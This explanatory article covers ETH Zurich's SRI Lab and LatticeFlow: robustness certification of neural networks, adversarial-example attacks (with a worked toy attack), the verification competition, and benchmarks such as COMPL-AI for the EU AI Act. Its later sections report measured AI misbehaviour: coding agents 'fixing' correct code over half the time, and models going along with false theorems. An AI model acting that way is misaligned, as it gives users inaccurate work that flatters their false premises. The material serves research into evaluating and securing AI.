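# Martin Vechev's SRI Lab at ETH Zurich and its spin-off LatticeFlow

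## The lab, its head and the problem of reliable AI

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab is a research group in the computer science department of ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. It is headed by Martin Vechev, a full professor there. From 2018 on, the lab became known for methods of proving mathematically that a neural network gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. Vechev and three ETH colleagues founded LatticeFlow, now LatticeFlow AI, in 2020 as a spin-off, a company that grows out of university research. It sells technical assessments, which test whether an AI system meets stated requirements. When ETH Zurich (2021) announced an early investment in the company, it described the founders' aim as "ensuring reliable and trustworthy AI".

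The lab and the company share people as well as that aim. Two of LatticeFlow's founders co-wrote papers that appear in *Safe Artificial Intelligence*, SRI Lab's list of its work on the subject up to 2021. Petar Tsankov's, from 2018, is on proofs, and Pavol Bielik's, from 2020, is on attacks. In 2024 both wrote with Vechev again, this time on a set of tests for language models under the European Union's AI Act. Tests work on a system of any size but cover only the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set, though the methods struggle with large networks.

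### From programs to neural networks

Vechev did his doctorate at Cambridge from 2003 to 2008 and worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York from 2007 to 2011, according to his SRI Lab page. He came to ETH in 2012. His field was program analysis, which is the study of how to work out automatically what a program can and cannot do. Many of his papers from those years, listed in *Martin T. Vechev*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, deal with programs whose parts run at the same time and may overwrite each other's data. Such faults can stay hidden through thousands of runs and then appear once, so testing is a poor way to find them. He was still an assistant professor in 2015, and his group was called the Software Reliability Lab, according to *Martin Vechev*, his profile for a conference that year.

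By then he had a second interest, learning from "big code", the mass of source code that programmers have put online. A 2014 paper used statistical language models to complete code. A system called JSNice turned obfuscated JavaScript back into readable code. Electronic Specifier's *The era of automated computer programming* reported that more than 200,000 developers and security professionals had used it by about 2017.

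The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the EU and associated countries, paid for much of this. Its first grant to Vechev, under its 2015 call, was 1.5 million euros for a project called BIGCODE. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the project aimed to write programs by statistical means, predict their properties and translate between programming languages. It led to DeepCode, a company whose software looks for defects in code. The security firm Snyk bought DeepCode in 2020. Vechev said in CORDIS's *Machine learning to make programming more reliable, efficient and secure* that the project's models were interpretable, meaning that people could inspect how a model reached a decision.

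The project's last periodic report, CORDIS's *Learning from Big Code*, also includes a result on the robustness of deep learning, "a problem beyond code". The group was bringing the techniques from that work back to models of code. Going by this report, some of the lab's work on neural networks developed under a grant about software.

The technical step from analysing ordinary programs to analysing neural networks was smaller than it may sound. A neural network is itself a program, consisting mostly of arithmetic, so a method that bounds the numbers a program can produce can in principle bound a network's scores. In 2015 and 2017 Vechev, his doctoral student Gagandeep Singh and the ETH professor Markus Püschel published faster ways of computing such bounds for ordinary programs. In 2019 the same three, with Timon Gehr, published *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks*.

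A second ERC grant, SafeAI, from the council's 2021 round, funded that idea directly with 2 million euros over five years. According to The Recursive, a news site on technology in south-eastern Europe, its parts were new methods for mathematically certifying machine learning models, ways of training models so that they can be certified, and open theoretical questions. Vechev told the site that he wanted systems people could rely on "with suitable mathematical guarantees, across any application domain of machine learning". That is a very broad promise, and the lab's later work on language models mostly lacks such guarantees.

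Vechev also founded INSAIT, the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology, in Sofia. The Bulgarian government set it up by decree in February 2021 as a special unit of Sofia University, in partnership with ETH and its sister institute EPFL in Lausanne, and committed about 85 million euros over ten years. It opened in April 2022. Vechev is its scientific director and chairs its supervisory board, which includes another ETH professor, Srdjan Capkun. The institute has its own programme, which includes BgGPT, a Bulgarian language model. INSAIT's *Secure and Trustworthy AI* also describes research there on detecting false statements in language models' output.

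INSAIT has working ties to Zurich. Nikola Konstantinov, for instance, was a postdoctoral researcher with Vechev at ETH before he joined INSAIT's faculty, and ETH, INSAIT and LatticeFlow released the AI Act tests together. LatticeFlow has a second office in Sofia. Tsankov told the MLOps Community podcast that the choice of city was "quite strategic", citing Vechev's initiative there.

### A change too small to see

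A program that sorts images illustrates the problem behind the lab's proofs. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an image just enough that the model misclassifies it, as a researcher explained in AIhub's *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025). The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change can be too slight for a person to notice.

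A toy classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it sorts greyscale pictures, 28 pixels by 28, into cats and dogs. Each of the 784 pixels has a grey level between 0 (black) and 255 (white). The classifier multiplies each level by a weight, either +1 or −1, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Take a picture with a total of 1,000 and no pixels close to pure black or pure white. An attacker changes every pixel by two levels, down where the weight is +1 and up where it is −1. Nobody would notice such a small change, but each pixel now adds 2 less to the total. Together, the 784 changes lower the total by 1,568, to −568, so the classifier answers "dog".

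Local robustness is the absence of such surprises around one input. A model is locally robust at a given input if it gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of it. Write x for the original picture, x′ for an altered one, ε for the permitted distance, and fᵢ(x) for the score that the model gives to class i. The model's answer is the class with the highest score, and the condition reads:

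for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x)

The double bars denote distance, measured in the toy case as the largest change to any one pixel, so the attack above has a distance of 2. The choice of measure matters because a picture rotated by a few degrees looks the same to a person but is far from the original by this measure.

The definition compares the model's answer only with the model's earlier answer, not with the truth, so a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. It also applies to one picture at a time, so a network may be robust around one photograph of a cat and fragile around the next.

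Random testing would almost certainly fail to show that the property is false. Suppose a tester tries a million random alterations of the toy classifier's picture, changing each pixel by at most two grey levels. Every pixel can take five values, so there are 5⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, and a million trials cover almost none of them. The bigger problem is that random changes mostly cancel out. A typical trial moves the total by about 40 points, but the answer flips only when the total drops by 1,000. The chance that any one trial changes the answer to dog is below one in 10⁶⁹, so the tester will almost certainly see a million passes.

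*Testing artificial intelligence*, an article about one of the lab's systems in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, points out that nobody can test all possible deviations of an image. Testers do better than chance by deliberately searching for bad inputs, as an attacker would. In the toy case, they can read the attack directly from the weights. In a real network, the search can get stuck, so a failed search may mean that the network is robust or only that the search was poor.

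This can go wrong even when there are many adversarial examples. Using a method called PARADE, researchers at the SRI Lab found single regions that provably contain up to 10⁵⁷³ adversarial examples made by changing pixel brightness. Even that many can be a tiny fraction of all the images such changes can produce.

Certification, or verification, instead proves mathematically that a model has a stated property for all inputs in a stated set. For the toy classifier, the proof is one subtraction. If each pixel may move by at most one level, the score can fall by at most 784 points, and 1,000 − 784 leaves 216, which is still above zero. This covers all 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures (about 10³⁷⁴) without running the classifier on any of them. The picture is therefore locally robust at ε = 1, but the earlier attack shows that it is not at ε = 2. A real network sends its numbers through many layers with a nonlinear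 step after each, so nobody can find the worst case this simply, and the research consists largely of finding ways around that.

A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case it is given. A cautious verifier for the toy classifier might allow for a loss of 1.5 points per pixel at ε = 1. It would then compute a possible loss of 1,176 and fail to prove the property, although the property holds. This verifier is sound but not complete. One that declared the property proved after trying a million random pictures would be unsound, which is a far worse defect for safety.

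Not everyone uses "certify" so strictly. PROSAC, the method in the AIhub interview, relies on statistics, and the lab has long worked on certificates that hold only with high probability. How much proof a system needs also depends on its use. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) hold that formal verification is especially necessary in safety-critical uses.

### The turn to language models

In a March 2021 interview for ERC's *Building the next generation AI systems* (2021), Vechev said that every lab and company was still decades away from an AI able to do any task a human can. He said that language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, "completely fail when tasks require abstraction and reasoning". He considered his own approach, which combined statistical learning with older methods of symbolic search, far superior. He also said that Europe could lead in the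 safety, robustness and fairness of AI models, though founders still had an easier time in the United States.

The opinion about language models now looks wrong, because they reason well enough that his own lab tests them on problems from mathematics competitions. The remark about Europe fits what he has done since, in Zurich and in Sofia.

His publications show when the change of course happened. His first preprint mainly about large language models is from December 2022 and presents a query language for prompting them. The table groups his journal and conference papers in dblp based on their titles, and a few could be classified differently.

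| Year | All papers | Robustness certification | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 2024 | 23 | 2 | 14 |
| 2025 | 17 | 3 | 12 |

If proofs of fairness and related guarantees are included, certification's share in 2022 was about half. So the switch happened between 2023 and 2024, roughly in the middle of the five years in which SafeAI was to fund certification research. ERC grants give researchers a lot of freedom, and the older work has continued on a smaller scale.

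The lab's main course on the subject changed in the same direction. In the SRI Lab (2021) version, seven of fourteen lecture dates covered certification or training networks for it. By 2025, the SRI Lab devoted four of thirteen dates to certification, as many as to attacks on language models and their privacy, watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-written text) and evaluation combined. LatticeFlow gave the last lecture of that term, on AI governance.

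In 2026 the SRI Lab describes its field as reliable, secure and trustworthy machine learning, "with emphasis on large language models". Robustness and fairness certification is one item in a long list, between privacy in federated learning (training one model on data that stays with many owners) and quantum computing. In March the group reported a reliability finding based on measurement rather than proof, that when code is already correct, coding agents still try to "fix" it more than half the time.

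Some of the people have moved as well. Mark Niklas Müller led the certification research at the SRI Lab for two years and helped run the field's international competition in 2022. He is now chief technology officer of LogicStar, another of the lab's spin-offs, and works on agents that repair bugs.

Part of the explanation is probably just where interest and users went after 2022. The size of the systems must have mattered too. In Leiden University's *Computers don't byte*, Jan van Rijn, who works on verification there, names size as a main obstacle because systems like ChatGPT are too large for existing methods to verify efficiently.

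## How the lab proves that a network is robust

A real network has nonlinear steps, so its proof can't be as short as the toy classifier's. The most common such step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Because of these steps, a pixel that matters in one picture may have no effect in another, so nobody can find the worst case just by looking at the weights.

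The lab uses abstract interpretation, in which the verifier encloses all the allowed inputs in a simple shape instead of running the network on them one at a time. It then pushes the shape through the network, computing for each layer a new shape that contains everything the layer could output. If the same class has the highest score everywhere in the final shape, the proof is complete, because that shape contains the scores for every allowed input. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the shape may also contain scores that the network never produces. The basic method is therefore sound but not complete. Its success depends largely on the kind of shape used, which is called the abstract domain.

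### Boxes and zonotopes

The simplest domain is the box, which gives every number in the network its own interval. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use a tiny network that shows where boxes fail. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both sums range from −2 to 2, so a and b each range from 0 to 2, and boxes give an upper bound of 4 for a + b. The true maximum is 2. When a is 2, both inputs are 1, so b is 0. A box can't represent this dependence because it keeps a separate range for each value.

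Zonotopes keep some of the relationships between numbers. A zonotope describes each number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, which can each vary between −1 and 1. When two numbers contain equal and opposite multiples of the same noise term, the term cancels in their sum. Zonotopes handle multiplication by weights and addition exactly, but they have to approximate an unstable ReLU, one whose input may be negative or positive. Its graph has a kink, so the zonotope covers it with a straight band and adds a new noise term for the band's width. In the example, the band for a runs from ½(x₁ + x₂) to ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1, and the band for b from ½(x₁ − x₂) to ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. When a and b are added, x₂ cancels, so a + b lies between x₁ and x₁ + 2, and its upper bound drops from 4 to 3.

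*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) presented the lab's verifier of the same name, which applied zonotopes to neural networks. AI2 took its domains ready-made from program analysis. Later that year, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) described AI2's successor, DeepZ, which uses approximations designed for neural networks, including the band above. In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues ran DeepZ on a network with 88,500 hidden units that reads handwritten digits. They set ε to 0.1 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, so every pixel could change by up to about 25 grey levels. That is a large change, though digits are an easy case because they are nearly black and white. DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of the images and took 133 seconds on average.

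### DeepPoly

The zonotope's band has an obvious flaw, which is that it dips below zero although a ReLU never does. In DeepPoly, the 2019 paper's domain, the lower edge can have a different slope from the upper one. Every neuron gets one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound in terms of earlier neurons, as well as a plain interval. For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y, the bounds are

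y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), and either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x

The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph, which never rises above that line. Both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are valid lower bounds. DeepPoly uses the one that leaves less area between the lower and upper bounds, which is y ≥ 0 when u is at most −l and y ≥ x otherwise. Keeping both would be more precise, but a sum of p such neurons would then have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds.

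In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so a ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and b ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding these gives a + b ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The analysis gets tighter bounds than boxes do because it substitutes formulas all the way back to the inputs before putting in any numbers. This substitution also takes the most computation. For each neuron, the work grows with the number of layers times the square of the widest layer's size.

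The rest of the network shows why this helps. The second layer computes c = ReLU(a + b) and d = ReLU(a − b). One class scores c + d + 1 and the other scores d, so the network is robust here if the first score is always larger. With boxes, the first score is at least 1 and the second is at most 2, so the lower bound on their difference is only −1 and the proof fails. But d appears in both scores, so subtracting the formulas first leaves c + 1, which is at least 1 because c cannot be negative. The network therefore gives the same answer for every input in the square.

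| Method | Bounds on a + b | Lower bound on the difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0 to 4 | −1 (no proof) |
| Zonotopes, with DeepZ's band | −1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| DeepPoly | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| True values | 0 to 2 | 1 |

Zonotopes also succeed in this case, but by a smaller margin, because they wrongly allow a + b to be negative and that error carries over into c. Such errors accumulate across dozens of layers.

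### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

These calculations assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds first and to 1 if it subtracts first. A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware. A verifier that ignores rounding can declare a property proved even though the running network violates it. According to the DeepPoly paper, two competing verifiers of the time were unsound for this reason. The lab designed DeepZ and DeepPoly so that their bounds also cover rounding errors.

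The problem persists in the field's annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where verifiers either prove properties or find counterexamples, meaning inputs that violate them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples stopped working when the organisers replayed them on different hardware. For 2026 the organisers chose one reference version of the software. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but cannot make them independent of the implementation.

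The verifier can also be wrong. Researchers usually prove by hand that a new domain is sound, and hand proofs can contain mistakes. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that checks the mathematics automatically. The group, at the University of Illinois, includes Gagandeep Singh, who developed DeepPoly at ETH. ProveSound checks a verifier's rules but not its code, which can still contain bugs. The competition therefore includes test problems with known answers. In 2025, under their stricter scoring, the organisers marked five answers from the runner-up, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. That is few among more than 2,400 solved problems, but a sound verifier should not produce any.

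### Several neurons at once, and case by case

DeepPoly's bound of 3 on a + b is still above the true maximum of 2, and no method that treats each ReLU separately can close the gap. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a and b are both 1, but their upper lines each allow 1.5. The lab's 2019 method, kPoly, bounds small groups of neurons together, and treating a and b as a pair gives the exact bound, a + b ≤ 2. This can take a lot of computation, because a group of k unstable neurons has up to 2ᵏ combinations of "on" and "off", and a wide layer has a huge number of possible groups. PRIMA, which followed, computes the joint bounds approximately, so it can handle more groups.

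The other remedy is to split into cases. If both sums in the example are positive, a + b equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, a + b equals that sum, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, a + b is 0. Within each case every ReLU is a straight line, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it. This approach, called branch and bound, makes a verifier complete, at least in exact arithmetic, because it can keep splitting until it has settled every case. But 50 unstable neurons have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so in practice a verifier bounds a whole group of cases at once and splits the group only if it can't yet settle it. The lab's MN-BaB, from 2022, combines splitting with multi-neuron bounds, which leaves fewer cases to split.

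Even so, verifiers run out of time on many problems. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness questions about six networks trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 unanswered, as Ladner and colleagues report. For one of the networks, it left 14% unanswered.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

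A network trained only for accuracy tends to be hard to certify, because its bounds widen quickly from layer to layer. Certified training addresses this by changing the network. The lab's DiffAI, from 2018, uses the fact that bounds are computed with ordinary arithmetic, so they can be part of training. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. The loss normally depends on the network's scores for a picture, but in DiffAI it depends on the worst scores that the bounds allow for any permitted alteration of the picture. A low loss then means that the network is provably right for every permitted alteration.

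Training with plain boxes often produced networks with higher certified accuracy than training with tighter domains, although the DeepPoly paper says its tighter bounds should train better networks. Later work at the lab traced this to how the loss behaves as the weights change. DeepPoly's lower bound, for example, can jump. For an input range of −2 to 2, DeepPoly uses the rule y ≥ 0, so the neuron's lower bound is 0. If a tiny change in the weights stretches the range to 2.01, the rule switches to y ≥ x and the lower bound falls to −2. Training relies on small changes in the weights having small effects, so jumps like this interfere with it, whereas the bounds from boxes are loose but change smoothly.

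To keep the boxes small through every layer, a network has to give up some of its ability to tell pictures apart. SABR, which the lab published in 2023, reduces this loss. It first searches for an adversarial example in the permitted region and then pushes only a small box around that point through the network. This proves nothing about the rest of the region during training, but a separate verifier does the proving afterwards. The resulting networks had higher ordinary and certified accuracy than those of earlier methods.

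By then there were many such methods, and different groups had tuned them with varying care. In CTBench, the lab retrained the main ones under the same conditions with well-chosen settings. Nearly all did better than their published results. The newer methods' lead over the older ones shrank considerably, which showed that some of the apparent progress had come from weak baselines.

Kaulen trained his networks with a separate library called CTRAIN, and their results give an idea of what certified training now achieves. The table covers the four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness.

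| ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unanswered after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Networks with no such training get more than 95% of these pictures right, so even the smallest guarantee here lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. At ε = 8/255, a change that is still hard for a person to see, the network gets more than four pictures in ten wrong even without an attack, which few buyers would accept. The wide network at 2/255 may be more robust than the narrower one, since its certified accuracy could rise by up to 14.33 points if the verifier had more time.

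### What a proof covers

A change of 2/255 is two levels per pixel, the same as in the attack on the toy classifier. Real cameras bring larger changes, such as a tilt, that shift most of the pixels at once. The lab responded by describing such changes directly. The DeepPoly paper includes what the lab believed to be the first proofs that a network withstands rotation, obtained by splitting the range of angles into small pieces and proving robustness for each one. Progress on such changes has been slow. One problem set in the 2026 competition concerns a camera moving through a room, with an example distance of a hundredth of a millimetre.

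The proofs so far also cover only the surroundings of particular pictures, whereas a deployed system receives new ones. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, prove robustness for all inputs at once, provided that the network is confident in its answers. Their tool, which builds on zonotopes, reaches layers of 500 neurons, while the earlier tool they compare it against could handle 15 ReLU neurons. That is a big step, but these networks are still tiny compared with those for which local proofs are possible.

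Certification works best where the network is small and its inputs have a clear physical meaning. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. A verifier can check a rule for a whole range of flight situations, for instance that the network never rates a sharp turn as the worst option when another aircraft is coming head-on. Engineers can now run such checks from MATLAB, a commercial program, as MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) explains.

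### The verification competition

Most outside users got the lab's verifiers through ERAN, a software package that includes DeepZ and DeepPoly. When LatticeFlow announced its first funding, it said in a press release carried by Startupticker that ERAN had "achieved the highest score at VNN-COMP'20", ahead of teams from MIT, Oxford and elsewhere.

The organisers' report, *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), describes the 2020 event as a "friendly competition" with no winner. Each team ran its own tool on its own machines, which had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, so the results were not comparable. Mark Niklas Müller, who co-wrote the report, was a member of the SRI Lab. A participating team from Imperial College London, SAIL (2020), also wrote at the time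 that the tools "were not ranked". Adding up the teams' own figures may well put ERAN first, but that was not an official result, and the unequal hardware would make it weak evidence of which verifier was best.

The lab did well once the competition began ranking entries. ERAN came third in 2021, tied with Oxford's entry by some counts, and MN-BaB came second in 2022. Brix and colleagues credit ERAN with introducing multi-neuron bounds to the competition, and the top two teams in 2022 both used constraints of this general kind. The lab also paid for the teams' test runs that year.

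α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, has won every edition of the competition from 2021 to 2026. It propagates linear bounds much as DeepPoly does, runs on graphics processors and adds branch and bound. The 2025 and 2026 lists of entrants contain no tool from ETH. Two researchers at Stony Brook University took second place in 2026 with vibecheck, which they had the AI coding tool Claude Code write over two months. A competitive verifier therefore no longer takes a specialised group years to write. The lab's ideas are still in use, since vibecheck and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, both use zonotopes among other techniques.

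The networks in the 2026 competition have between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The largest is an image classifier that has been in the competition since 2022, so the upper limit has not risen in four years. Its size also makes the field look more advanced than it is, because some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. One problem set is devoted to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its two networks have at most 76,000 parameters, while today's large language models have many billions. Because transformers are hard to verify, the networks' designers reduced the number of layers. Two other sets also include transformers, but those networks have only four or five inputs that can vary.

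The networks in one problem set sort sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is the network's input. The verifier proves that the network gives the same answer for a whole region of inputs around a sentence and its rephrasings. But the network has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the language model.

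## How the lab and LatticeFlow measure language models

Large language models are too big for the lab's proofs, so the lab and LatticeFlow measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In one of their tests, a model answers 74 yes/no questions, some deliberately misleading, about whether it is human or a machine. The score is the share of answers in which the model denies being human.

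A benchmark can show that a model has a fault, but it is poor evidence that the model has no others. A model that fails 4% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of answering all 74 questions correctly. So if the questions were a random sample of what users ask, a perfect score would show with roughly 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 4%. But the researchers generated the questions themselves, so even this weak guarantee doesn't hold.

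### False theorems and correct code

Some of the lab's benchmarks measure models' tendency to go along with a false premise, which ordinary accuracy scores miss. For BrokenMath, from October 2025, the researchers took problems from that year's mathematics competitions and had a language model turn them into false statements, which an expert reviewed. They asked models to prove these statements and used another language model to grade the answers. GPT-5, the best model in the test, went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

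In March 2026 the lab found that coding agents tried to "fix" correct code more than half the time, which looks like a related fault. The request falsely implies that the theorem holds in one case and that the code has a bug in the other. A benchmark with only true theorems and broken code would not reveal either fault, however many tasks it had.

### From the AI Act to a score

COMPL-AI, which ETH, INSAIT and LatticeFlow released in October 2024, uses benchmarks to test language models against the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but does not specify how to measure it. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) start from six ethical principles in the Act, derive 18 technical requirements from its articles, and assign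 benchmarks to as many as they can.

| Principle in the Act | Technical requirements | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None for the model itself | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability, resilience to cyberattacks, corrigibility | Does the model still answer correctly when the question contains spelling errors? |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data, no copyright infringement, user privacy | Given the start of a passage from a copyrighted book, does the model reproduce the rest? |
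| Transparency | Eight, including interpretability, disclosure of AI presence and traceability | Does the model deny being human? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias, absence of discrimination | Does a person's sex change the model's judgement of their income? |
| Social and environmental well-being | Environmental impact, harmful content | Does the model complete a harmless but ambiguous sentence with toxic text? |

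The Act has different rules for high-risk systems, for general-purpose models and for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. COMPL-AI combines all three sets and labels each requirement with the categories it applies to, so a provider can pick out the relevant ones. It tests only the model, without the filters and other software a company might put around it.

Traceability is the clearest example of how an article of the Act becomes a number. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output so that a machine can detect it as artificial. The best tool for this was a watermark. In one common design, the software uses a secret rule to select half the vocabulary as favoured for each next word, and makes the model more likely to choose from that half. Someone who knows the rule can then count the favoured words in a text. A person writing 200 words would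 use about 100 favoured words by chance, and the probability of using 130 or more is below one in 50,000.

To run the benchmark, the provider has to supply access to a watermark detector. The benchmark measures how often the detector recognises watermarked text, before and after paraphrasing, and how often it wrongly flags other text. None of the 12 models that Guldimann and colleagues tested had a built-in watermark, so all 12 scored 0.

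The 0 means only that the models alone do not meet the requirement. A product that uses them could still comply with Article 50(2), which applies to providers of AI systems, because the provider could add the marking in its own software. COMPL-AI does not examine that software.

### The results for 12 models

Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on nine open models and three closed ones. Every benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, and COMPL-AI averages these scores at each stage. All 12 models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the results for half of the models.

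| Model | Robustness and safety | Transparency | Fairness | Privacy | Social and environmental | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
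| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

Small models generally did badly on robustness, but age seems to have mattered too, since Llama 3-8B beat Llama 2-70B, an older model almost nine times its size. No model scored above 0.68 on fairness. Guldimann and colleagues think models probably had such weaknesses because developers had concentrated on capabilities. Some figures for the closed models are less comparable, because the researchers could not run every benchmark on them and took some scores from the developers' reports.

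The overall scores understate the differences between the models. They match a plain average of the scores on the five principles, and every model scored at least 0.96 on two of those. On the other three, GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.74 and Mistral-7B 0.55, a wider gap than between their overall scores of 0.84 and 0.72.

The near-perfect privacy scores are weak evidence that the models protect personal data. All 12 models got full marks because the tests could not detect memorised data in any of them. Guldimann and colleagues had no access to most of the models' training data, so they tried to extract personal details found in the Pile, a public collection of text used to train many open models. A model that had memorised email addresses from another source would also pass.

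### Whether a score can show compliance

Guldimann and colleagues write that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software" and warn against reading its results as legally binding. But they also write that their findings agree with an earlier study's conclusion that no current model fully complied with the Act. LatticeFlow has been bolder in its publicity. In one headline in LatticeFlow AI's *News*, the company announced that COMPL-AI had found "critical compliance gaps" in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In another, it described open models as "proven secure" for business use on the basis of an evaluation. No benchmark can prove a language model secure in the sense in which the lab proves things about small networks. The company also evaluated the Swiss open model and asked in the headline whether it was ready for business.

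The overall score cannot measure compliance because it is an average. Guldimann and colleagues weight the requirements equally because the Act does not rank them. But each obligation applies separately, so a provider cannot make up for a missing watermark with excellent results on toxicity. The score also has no pass mark. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but does not specify whether 0.83 is appropriate for a system that screens job applicants.

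Some benchmarks also measure something different from what the law requires. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including ways to respect authors who have opted out of data mining. COMPL-AI checks whether the model reproduces passages from books, so a provider could get a perfect score without having any policy, or lose points despite having a careful one.

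The gap is wider for interpretability. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people using them to interpret the output. Since no method explains the workings of a large language model well enough, COMPL-AI measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual formula, called expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and adds up the gaps:

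ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, that group has a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap helps a user judge how far to trust the model's stated confidence, but it doesn't explain why the model rejected an applicant.

Two requirements, corrigibility and explainability, have no usable benchmark. Corrigibility here means how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. It lacks a clear technical definition and depends heavily on the rest of the system. Language models can write explanations of their answers, but Guldimann and colleagues consider these too unreliable to count as explainability.

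Benchmarks still matter legally. For models with systemic risk, the Act requires evaluations with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, whatever the scores turn out to be, and the results have to go into the technical documentation.

### AI Atlas and its forty frameworks

In April 2026 the company extended this approach beyond the AI Act by launching AI Atlas, a free public registry that links governance frameworks to tests (LatticeFlow AI, 2026). The registry has since grown to more than 40 frameworks, according to LatticeFlow AI's *Atlas*. They include guidance from the Swiss financial regulator FINMA and lists of common security risks from OWASP, a software security foundation.

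The registry is open to everyone, but the tests run on LatticeFlow's platform. A customer chooses a framework, runs the matching tests on its own system and receives risk scores. Ready-made test packages cover areas such as bias in screening job candidates, medical reasoning and whether a chatbot's answers stay faithful to the documents it has retrieved. Atlas also takes the intended use into account, so a chatbot that gives financial advice gets its own metrics and data. This partly fixes a limitation of COMPL-AI, which tests only the bare model even though the same model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another.

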